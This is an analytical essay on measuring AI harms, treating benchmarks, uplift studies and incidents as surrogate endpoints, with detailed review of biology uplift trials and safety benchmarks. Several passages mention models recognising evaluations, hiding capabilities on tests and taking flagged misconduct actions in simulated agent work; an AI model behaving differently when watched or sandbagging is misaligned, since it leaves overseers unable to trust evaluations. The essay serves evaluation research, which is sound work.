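The harm that a release adds also depends on what people could use before. Similarly, a drug's measured benefit depends on whether a trial compares it with a placebo or the best existing treatment. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which people without a science education tried to plan the reconstruction of a virus. Those who used Kimi K3, which was already public, averaged 6.6, compared with 0.4 for those who used the new model, Beam. If that result is right, Beam's release gives novices no new help with this task. But the difference was not statistically significant, and Beam's developers treat it as one piece of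 evidence among several. The low score with Beam could also reflect either limited knowledge or refusals to help, which a determined user might get around.

Another weakness of comparing each new model with the latest public one is that a long series of releases can add a great deal of harm even if each adds too little to look dangerous.

A drug's composition stays the same after approval, but AI developers keep adjusting safeguards after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks models on a benchmark of 542 biology prompts, with separate scores for refusing hazardous requests and answering benign ones. Between two runs, the share of hazardous prompts that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 46% to 74%. For xAI's Grok 4.7, it fell from 88.5% to about 80% within a month. A refusal rate measured at launch may therefore not reflect the safeguards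 in place later.

### Five kinds of harm

In cybersecurity, much as in biology, a model can be capable of harmful tasks that its safeguards block. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports the model's scores on tests of writing exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws, but also reports that the released version blocks requests to create them.

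Measures of the other harms are more varied. OpenAI reports how safely GPT-6 Astra handles requests for help with fraud. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots on scenarios involving American teenagers in mental distress and graded the replies on skills such as showing empathy. For AI agents, which carry out computer tasks on their own, Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks in which OpenAI counted signs of serious misconduct by the model.

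| Kind of harm | Measures in use | Current example | Steps between the measure and the harm | Harm outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Virology and laboratory benchmarks, refusal rates, uplift studies | SecureBio measured about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra on the Virology Capabilities Test, against 21.6% for experts | Someone wants to attack, gets past the safeguards, obtains materials, succeeds in the laboratory and releases the pathogen | Illness and death |
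| Cyberattack | Exploit-writing benchmarks, simulated break-ins, refusal rates | Android Central reports 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym for GPT-6 Astra | An attacker gets past the safeguards, finds a target that hasn't fixed the flaw and avoids detection | Stolen money, lost services, injuries if a hospital's systems fail |
| Persuasion | Experiments on changes of opinion, tests of requests for help with fraud | OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles requests to help commit fraud more safely than its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol | The message reaches a victim, who believes it and acts on it before anyone steps in | Lost savings, harmful decisions based on false beliefs |
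| Injury to users' health or wellbeing | Graded replies to medical and mental health questions, checks on limits for under-18s | Yu and colleagues rated 12.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies below "Good" in scenarios about suicide attempts | A user in that situation asks, acts on a bad reply and gets no better help elsewhere | Self-harm, suicide, wrong or late treatment |
| Unauthorised action by AI agents | Flagged actions in simulated work, tests of whether an agent publishes harmful code | Futurum Group reports about half as many high-severity flags for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol | An agent in real use meets a similar situation, has the access to act and does damage before anyone stops it | Destroyed data, break-ins, financial loss |

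AI harm measures differ in how many steps separate them from the harm. An action flagged in a simulation might be the same action that would do damage if the agent took it in real use. A correct answer about virology could lead to an outbreak only after many more steps, each of which someone would have to choose to take.

An agent may behave differently if it recognises a test. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, discusses the system card, OpenAI's report on its safety tests. OpenAI writes there that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of misconduct but showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. This makes the similar scores weaker evidence that the two models behave similarly in real use. Drug trials don't have this problem, because a drug can't detect that it is being tested.

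Persuasion is the easiest of the five to study in people like the potential victims. Researchers can randomly assign volunteers to talk with a model about a harmless topic, then measure whether their opinions changed. This doesn't show whether the change lasts or how many people a real campaign would reach. OpenAI's fraud test is further from the harm because it measures whether the model helps the fraudster and involves no victim.

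In health, a refusal can itself do harm. If a chatbot declined every conversation about self-harm, it would give no bad advice, but some teenagers would lose the only help they had looked for. A developer who tracked only the rate of bad replies would see an improvement, just as doctors saw irregular heartbeats disappear. OpenAI partly guards against this by reporting unnecessary refusals of harmless requests as well as unsafe answers. The figures can still be wrong. In September 2026 OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's results on HealthBench, a benchmark for health questions, because it had misconfigured the test.

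### What eight laboratories reported

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025, for the research organisation Epoch AI) reviews what eight AI companies had published about their biological tests by June 2025. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Meta said it ran tests but gave few details. xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing on whether they had done any.

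Ho and Berg found the benchmarks easier to interpret than the companies' private tests because anyone could look at sample questions. One popular test requires the model to find errors inserted into published laboratory instructions, but a real attacker could look up the correct instructions. Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test more informative because it covers practical know-how that is hard to find in print. The best model at the time scored 43.8% on it, compared with the 61% that SecureBio measured in late 2026.

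Their main conclusion is that a model with low benchmark scores probably adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous, because no benchmark includes the physical work or equipment an attacker would need. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in tightening its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, since the tests could no longer rule out serious danger. The survey is now well over a year old, so its percentages describe an earlier generation of models.

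### Proxies for proxies

The same gap appears in safety testing generally. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested only for risks that researchers already knew about, using fixed ways of provoking them. In 143, the model received a single message, although people usually have longer conversations with chatbots. The main result of 166 was a pass or fail rate, which gives a mildly rude reply the same weight as instructions for a bomb. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. They coded the benchmarks by hand and ask readers to treat the counts as indicative.

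They describe a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure, in which researchers first translate an abstract idea such as safety into a set of prompts, and then reduce the model's answers to a number. Each step can lose something. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test with a longer chain. OpenAI asks the model to invent new methods for predictions in computational biology and grades their accuracy and novelty. The company calls this "a useful proxy" for scientific creativity, which it tests because creativity might open up dangerous lines of research that are hard to foresee. The test therefore uses accurate predictions about enzymes as a surrogate for creativity, and creativity as a surrogate for a danger that nobody has yet identified.

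*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses the term "proxy displacement" for treating a convenient metric as a valid measure of something complex without evidence that it is one. The medical equivalent is using a correlate as a surrogate endpoint without the trials needed to validate it. For most AI harm measures, nobody has even shown a correlation with the harm itself.

Yu and colleagues suggest shortening the chain by taking account of how often real users make each kind of request:

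calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries of that kind

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. It refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 84.8% of those about sexual content, so it answered about seven times as large a share of the sexual prompts. But users also ask about sexual content far more often (5.93% of real queries, against 0.05% for self-harm). Multiplying the two gives about 1 answered self-harm request in 100,000 queries and about 9 answered sexual requests in 1,000, a difference of roughly 800 times. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, about 1.2 in 1,000, which does not follow from its formula.)

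The number of users matters too. In the suicide-attempt scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each gave poor replies 12.5% of the time. Yu and colleagues assumed that 59% of the teenagers who ask AI about their mental health use ChatGPT and 3% use Claude, and so estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol's potential burden of harm was about 14 times that of Claude Sonnet 5.

These estimates still measure exposure, not injury. Yu and colleagues say that the burden figure does not estimate how many teenagers come to harm. The figure also relies on an AI grader that agreed exactly with an expert on only 77% of 30 sampled replies. A severely harmful answer to a rare request can matter more than thousands of mildly harmful ones, so ranking harms requires knowing their severity as well as their frequency.

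### SecureBio's hierarchy of evidence

Medicine ranks evidence by how far one can trust it, and SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* does something similar for biological misuse. From weakest to strongest, its four tiers are:

1. **Theoretical arguments.** These include reasoning from past attempts at bioweapons, interviews with experts and forecasts. They are cheap, but they rarely persuade sceptics.
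2. **Evaluations ("evals").** These range from multiple-choice exams to experts questioning a model at length. Developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running it on a new model costs a fraction of that.
3. **Real-world uplift studies.** These take place in an actual laboratory, and one with enough participants costs millions of dollars.
4. **Actual incidents and near-misses.**

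SecureBio regards demonstrations, such as a transcript of a chatbot giving alarming advice, as a way to present evidence from the other tiers, not as a tier themselves.

Developers rely on evals because uplift studies are expensive. For the price of one good study, a group could build ten or more benchmarks and run them on every new model. SecureBio expects researchers to repeat uplift studies perhaps once a year, while developers release models far more often. SecureBio considers a cheap study with "10 friends" in a rented laboratory hardly better than anecdote.

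SecureBio also lists ways in which a benchmark can mislead:

- A developer with an incentive to stay below a safety threshold may get a low score without the underlying ability falling.
- A model may notice the test and hide what it can do, or the evaluators may fail to draw out its full ability.
- If the answers leaked into the training data, the score may be too high.

If a model clearly lacks some knowledge even after evaluators have tried hard to elicit it, it probably can't help anyone who needs that knowledge. A small uplift study that finds no effect is less reassuring, because it may have had too few volunteers to detect one. A careful benchmark can therefore be better evidence for ruling out a danger than a small uplift study, even though uplift studies rank a tier higher.

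Incidents, the top tier, are the harm outcomes themselves, but SecureBio doubts that even these would prove that AI made the difference, because it expects the first attackers who use AI to be people who were almost capable already. In medical terms, an incident is a clinical endpoint without a control group. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports Anthropic's September 2026 statement that it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Even if the company's account is right, it doesn't show whether the scientists meant harm or what they could have done without Claude.

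### Uplift studies are surrogates too

SecureBio compares evals with the laboratory experiments that precede trials of a drug in people. Uplift studies would then correspond to clinical trials that measure bone density instead of fractures, because they measure volunteers' success in a laboratory rather than actual attacks.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) defines "real uplift" as an AI system raising an untrained person's skills until they can competently perform a complex technical task. This definition doesn't cover what the person then does with those skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports the largest such study so far, acknowledges that it tested only part of the process. The researchers left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, split the work into separate tasks,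 some simpler than the real ones, and did not require any participant to carry out the whole process.

The design of an uplift study can bias its result in either direction. Ho and Berg point out that a study may overestimate the danger if the task is too easy or if the organisers provide equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. It may underestimate the danger if the volunteers are only modestly motivated and have weeks to work, since a committed attacker may have years.

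Results from one group of people may also not apply to another. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that a lone novice mostly gains information and still has to do the physical work, while an organised group can pool skills and equipment to act on the same information. States may gain proportionally less because they start with more ability, but a small improvement in a well-equipped programme could matter more in absolute terms. The paper recommends measuring five abilities separately: finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovering from failure. It also warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests, computer analyses and wet laboratories.

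Some measures called uplift don't have a control group. In tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, expert teams worked on a biological scenario with the model, and graders estimated that reproducing the results without it would have taken 15 working days. The estimate for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. A randomised study would have measured how teams performed without the model instead of relying on graders' estimates.

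SecureBio's order is reasonable if it ranks measures by how few steps separate them from an attack. An uplift study includes the human user, whom a benchmark leaves out. But health agencies' three-level scheme ranks measures by the evidence that they predict the outcome. On that scheme, both benchmarks and laboratory uplift are at level 3, the lowest, because each plausibly lies on the path to harm but nobody has the outcome data needed to place them higher. A benchmark that stands in for laboratory uplift is a surrogate for a surrogate, like remission at 30 months in follicular lymphoma, which was strongly linked to the intermediate surrogate, while that surrogate was only weakly linked to overall survival. Researchers can try to link benchmarks to uplift, but even a perfect correlation would leave the step from uplift to attacks unmeasured.

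### Uplift as the core metric

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that developers should report uplift as routinely as benchmark scores. The researchers, who work at MIT, want every study to have three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI system alone, and people with the AI system. The AI-only condition shows whether participants contributed anything or merely passed on the model's output. Their main measure is a ratio:

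U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without it

An uplift ratio (U) of 1 means the AI made no difference. The researchers suggest 5 as the smallest effect of safety concern, and they want studies with a 95% chance of detecting it. Missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so they would not accept a nonsignificant result as proof of safety. A developer would have to show that the uplift lies within set limits, much as a drug company does in a thorough QT study. Most of the earlier studies they list scored written plans or answers, and the reported ratios range from 0.94 to 2.5.

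A ratio is easy to compare across tasks, but it depends heavily on the baseline. If people without AI score 25 out of 100, U can't exceed 4, however dangerous the model is. Ho and Berg noticed this problem in Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4, which had a baseline of 25% and a threshold of five times the baseline. The threshold could be reached only if scores could go above 100%, and Anthropic hadn't published the range.

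At the other extreme, if nobody succeeds without AI, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag" that warrants the closest scrutiny. But in a small study with ten people in each group, one success with AI and none without would raise the flag, and that could easily happen by luck.

The ratio also doesn't show how much harm to expect. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 0.1% to 0.5% for one task and from 20% to 40% for another. U is 5 for the first task and 2 for the second, so only the first would reach the threshold of concern. But among 1,000 people who attempt each task, the AI adds 4 successes on the first and 200 on the second. Reporting the difference in success rates next to the ratio would avoid this problem.

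Vaccaro and colleagues accept that volunteers can't practise making weapons, so studies must use safe tasks instead. They propose checking these proxy tasks by comparing the uplift on each with the uplift on the task it represents, across many pairs. This is close to medicine's trial-level association, but their threshold is much lower than that of Germany's IQWiG, which considers a surrogate invalid at a correlation of 0.7 or less. Vaccaro and colleagues' main text gives an R squared above 0.25 as an example, and their appendix recommends a correlation of at least 0.25, which is an R squared of only about 0.06.

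Checking a proxy this way also requires measuring uplift on the dangerous task, which the proxy is meant to avoid. The MIT researchers propose instead to test proxies against similar safe tasks, then use a similarity score to extrapolate to the dangerous ones. The score combines ratings of features such as the expertise and materials a task requires. So far it has only been illustrated with an invented example, and nobody has tested it on real pairs of tasks.

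## Do biology benchmarks predict what novices can do in a laboratory?

Biological misuse is the area where researchers have come closest to checking a measure of AI harm against an outcome closer to the harm itself. They have measured how much AI models help untrained people answer hard biology questions, and how much models of the same generation help untrained people do laboratory work. Most of the evidence comes from two studies from February 2026, which found that AI helped a great deal with the questions but made no clear difference in the laboratory.

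### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave hard biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. ("In silico" means on a computer.) Some participants had only the web, while others also had leading large language models (LLMs) from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The problems came from eight task sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

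Ten of the participants had backgrounds such as English or philosophy. They answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI, so the researchers could compare each person's performance in both conditions. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. They worked on longer design and coding problems, usually one each, with AI access assigned at random.

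Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They label that interval as one for an odds ratio, which is further from 1 than the ratio of success rates whenever the two differ. The accuracies differ by a factor of about three and a half, which is still a large effect. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, compared with 22.2% for expert virologists without AI.

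The AI models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a test of molecular biology, the models scored 49.2% and the novices using them scored 25.3%, a gap that appeared even without any laboratory work. The clearest exception was a broad academic exam on which novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model scored 21.1%, but a few participants had found some of its questions posted online.

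AI did not improve scores on one of the eight task sets, a long virology design problem. People without AI averaged 58.2% and people with it averaged 53.4%. The organisers had given everyone the published paper that explains the method, so participants had to understand it but not find it. The organisers also accidentally left out part of the instructions. If having the paper explains this result, much of AI's benefit on the other task sets may come from finding information quickly, and that benefit would shrink for anyone who already had the right document.

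Earlier studies of written work had found much smaller gains from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes an OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant gain in accuracy over the internet alone. An exercise by the RAND research institute found no significant difference in how workable attack plans were with and without AI. Both studies used older models.

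### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial in which 153 people with almost no laboratory experience tried to teach themselves molecular biology in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the web plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and 76 to use the web with AI tools blocked. The models ran without their safety classifiers, which stop dangerous answers, so a poor result can't be due to that filtering.

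Participants could attend 39 sessions of four hours each. They received goals but no instructions and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could not ask anyone for help, online or in person. Staff checked each sample against a fixed standard without knowing which group it came from. The preregistered main endpoint was completion of three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

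Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

AI seemed to help most with growing cells. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, and they did so about six days sooner. The p-value was 0.059 on a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit, and would be nearly twice as large on a two-sided test. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant on the same one-sided test. That analysis excludes 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, so its groups are no longer fully randomized.

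The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group had more people reach every step except the last step of DNA assembly. These steps are not separate pieces of evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. A statistical model that allowed for the order of the steps put the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

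### Nine people finished

The interval is very wide because only nine people finished across both groups. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the risk ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. The interval's upper end, 2.62, corresponds to a success rate of about 17% with AI, compared with 6.6% without it, so the trial could not rule out a substantial uplift.

The researchers expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, which would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the effect with about 75 people per group. Many fewer finished. At the observed success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. By the usual formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubled success rate would need roughly 320 people per group, more than four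 times as many as took part.

The researchers fitted a model to all five tasks together, including accurate pipetting and RNA measurement. The estimated uplift on a "typical" task was 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, according to the model) of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered endpoint. Other models gave similar pooled estimates. An uplift of about 1.4 is a reasonable best guess, but the data are also compatible with no uplift.

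*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, says the main result "gives us some confidence there was not a large effect." Both intervals end well below 5, so this is fair if "large" means fivefold, the smallest uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues consider a safety concern, but it would be too strong if "large" meant double.

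### A pilot at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports an earlier and much smaller experiment. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, none with laboratory experience, tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. All ten could use the web, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three people in the AI group and one in the control group finished. If o1 made no difference, at least three of the four successes would still fall in the AI group about a quarter of the time.

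The paper's figures for two attempts are inconsistent. One more person in each group succeeded on the second try, which would bring the control group to two of five, but the paper reports three of five. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, and the researchers warn against treating the control group's success rate as an accurate estimate for unaided novices.

The pilot is more useful for its observations. In an earlier version of the experiment, a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. The o1 model did not make this mistake, but volunteers found its answers so long that reading them slowed the work.

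The Los Alamos researchers recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete, so that AI has room to help. The larger trial had such a task, but almost nobody in the AI group could complete it either. A task can only reveal uplift if people with AI have a realistic chance of finishing in the time allowed. The Los Alamos researchers also argue that people vary too much for formal significance testing to make much sense in uplift studies, and they recommend detailed descriptions instead. This is sensible for a study of ten people, but detailed observation can show how AI helps someone, not how much it helps on average, which is what a surrogate is supposed to predict.

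### What forecasters expected

While the 2025 trial was running, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict its result. They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions in many fields), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the answers in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

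| Completed all three core tasks | Web only | Web and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most people expected AI to roughly double the success rate. By mid-2025 o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, as a member of the trial team points out in a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Many forecasters presumably took such scores as a sign that AI would help in the laboratory too, and so used the benchmark as a surrogate.

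Virologists made the largest errors about how many novices would finish, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But their two median forecasts imply an uplift of 1.3, which is closer to the trial's post-hoc estimate than the superforecasters' 2.0 was. Neither ranking means much, because the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

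Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about the harm itself. Before the result, the median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance that in 2028 a human-caused outbreak, deliberate or accidental, would kill at least 100,000 people or do a trillion dollars of damage. After the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median would rise to 0.7%.

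The forecasters judged that the risk of a disaster would be about twice as high with a fivefold uplift in the laboratory. No one has outcome data to check this against. Health agencies receive the same kind of evidence when a drug company supports its surrogate with clinical opinion alone.

### Comparing the two February studies

| | Computer-based tasks | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 without a science background, 47 with technical training | 153, mostly undergraduates, half of them in biological fields |
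| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest task | 39 sessions of four hours |
| AI models | Mid-2025, normal safeguards | Mid-2025, safety classifiers off |
| Success means | A correct answer | Three finished laboratory tasks |
| Without AI | About 5% | 6.6% |
| With AI | Just over 17% | 5.2% |
| Effect (95% interval) | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The two intervals are on different scales, so it is a coincidence that they almost touch, at 2.62 and 2.63. Converted to an odds ratio, the laboratory interval runs from about 0.2 to 3.0, so the two overlap slightly. A rough test of the difference between the two effects still gives a p-value of about 0.02. Chance therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but the studies differed in too many ways to attribute it to the move from on-screen tasks to laboratory work.

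Participants in both studies used o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, although the laboratory group also got GPT-5 about two weeks before the end. Safeguards probably mattered little, since 89.6% of the people with AI in the computer study gave no sign of trouble getting past them. The participants are harder to compare than the models. Half of those in the laboratory were studying a biological subject, and AI may have helped them less because of what they already knew.

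The studies differed most in their tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* interprets the pair of results as a sign that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work, which is the natural interpretation. A proper test would give the same people both kinds of task. The two February studies supply one effect on the surrogate and one on the later outcome, but from different people. Together they provide less evidence than one drug trial, which measures both effects in the same patients and so supplies a single point on a graph of one effect against the other.

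These results show that a large effect on written biology questions can occur with little or no measurable effect in a laboratory. Anyone who had treated the benchmark as a validated surrogate in 2025 and expected the fourfold gain to carry over to the laboratory would have been wrong.

### Bad advice or unpractised hands

The novices may have failed in the laboratory because they lacked manual skill, in which case better advice from newer models would help only a little. If they failed because the advice was wrong, the uplift could grow quickly as models improve.

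The trial's data partly supported the first explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if people need to watch a technique to learn it. People who used AI more did not do significantly better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less confident that the models were helping, while the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

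But the models also often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. One of the researchers, Joe Torres, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Many participants were also poor at getting help from the models. Although a photograph is an easy way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image.

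In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND used the records to rebuild each participant's timeline and read the conversations with the models (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They began with a part of the DNA assembly task that needs no laboratory skill, in which participants had to work out which pieces of DNA would fit together and how to join them.

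In the original analysis, choosing the right materials had looked easy. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials, and the trial recorded 56 of them as having asked for the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, so about four in five of the 56 appeared to have failed in the laboratory work. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks for what people had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven had used the wrong pieces, and another four had the right pieces but used the wrong method.

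That leaves 29 people with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of them (41%) completed the task, about double the 21% from the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper figure, since nobody knows how the others would have done with a sound plan. People who picked the right pieces were probably more careful or more able, so the others would likely have done worse. Even if all 60 people in the AI group had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed this task instead of 12, and they would still have had the other two core tasks to do.

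The notebooks record what people did, not what the models told them, and some novices may have misread or ignored good advice. The recount of the AI group also can't show uplift without a matching count for the control group, whose members had to make the same choice from web pages. Still, the recount is strong evidence against the idea that the models gave good advice and the novices lacked the manual skill to carry it out. It also fits the finding that the AI group was ahead at every stage of DNA assembly except the last.

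Rodriguez and colleagues report that the mid-2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models do not, and performed much worse on badly written prompts. They conclude that a new trial could find more uplift. SecureBio has a stake in this question, since it built the Virology Capabilities Test and several of its scientists worked on the computer-based study. Better advice on a computational step is another surrogate endpoint, and may or may not lead to finished work.

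### The argument over tacit knowledge

"Tacit knowledge" is know-how that people pick up by practice and find hard to write down. Biosecurity experts have long cited it as a reason why instructions alone won't let an amateur make a weapon. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), also from SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a teacher, or weeks without one. They put learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions at months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure at years.

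Jia and colleagues think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, and they point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022. That figure shows many people can learn laboratory work, but nearly all those graduates had teachers. The 2025 trial is better evidence on people working alone, and it partly supports Jia and colleagues' view. More than half of the control group learned to grow human cells with no teacher and no AI, although the trial's advisers had expected this to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge.

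The other two core tasks went much worse. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, says in Hindustan Times that unleashing a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. Jia and colleagues would agree that learning to solve unfamiliar problems takes years, but they disagree with sceptics about whether an attacker would need that ability.

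Benchmarks such as the Virology Capabilities Test cover the part of this know-how that can be written down, and a model that gives good answers can pass it on. A written test can't measure muscle memory or knowledge spread across a team. The test's value as a surrogate therefore depends on which kind of knowledge is holding people back, and the transcripts suggest that in 2025 it was often the kind that can be written down.

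### Are novices the right people to study?

Some critics think the trial tested the wrong people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees, and the FBI concluded that an army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001. People with training know what to ask, can spot a wrong answer and can already handle the equipment, so they should benefit from a better model before novices do. On this view, a regulator who waits for novices to succeed will get the warning late.

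The trial's researchers give a similar reason for the gap between benchmark and laboratory results. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language and can use the answers, but a novice may not know which question to ask next. If so, a high benchmark score could be a fair surrogate for uplift among professionals but a poor one among students, just as cholesterol was a better surrogate for statins than for older drugs.

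One reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would attempt an attack, and that a country has 100 million adults without biological training and 100,000 with it. On average, it would have 100 willing novices and 0.1 willing experts. Experts would be the greater danger only if each were more than 1,000 times as likely to succeed. That might well be true today, because a novice's chance of completing a whole attack could be close to zero. The calculation also assumes that the two groups stay separate, but a determined enough novice can get a biology degree or recruit people who have one.

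Both novices and experts matter, and results for one group do not transfer to the other. Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of AI assistance for experts. METR expects such trials to be much harder to run. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure, and the work needs closer oversight. Experts also differ from one another far more than novices do, so randomly assigning a small number could easily produce unequal groups. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving each expert two matched tasks in random order, one with AI and one without, much as Zhang and colleagues did with ten non-scientists. However, what the experts learned on the first task might carry over to the second.

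There also appears to be no published laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models. Forecasters who had seen the 2025 result expected 7% of an AI group to finish in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030, which is hard to reconcile with SecureBio's view that the main errors have gone. The shortage of people who can run such a trial is a bigger obstacle than money. METR puts the cost of the 2025 trial at $1.9 million, between an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. The trial took four people more than a year to run, and four new frontier models came out while the participants were still in the laboratory.

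## Do test scores predict outcomes in fields where the outcomes can be counted?

Some uses of AI have outcomes that researchers can count within hours or months, such as whether someone recognises a medical emergency, finishes a piece of software or gives money away. Most of these outcomes are not harms, but researchers can use them to check whether a quick measurement predicts what happens when people use the system. If such predictions often fail, there is less reason to trust them for outcomes that nobody can count, such as biological attacks.

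### Medical advice from chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten short accounts of someone who falls ill at home, and revised each one until they agreed which of five responses, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance, was right. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the medical conditions relevant to each case.

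The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Participants judged up to two cases each, choosing a response and naming the conditions behind their choice, until every group had produced 600 answers.

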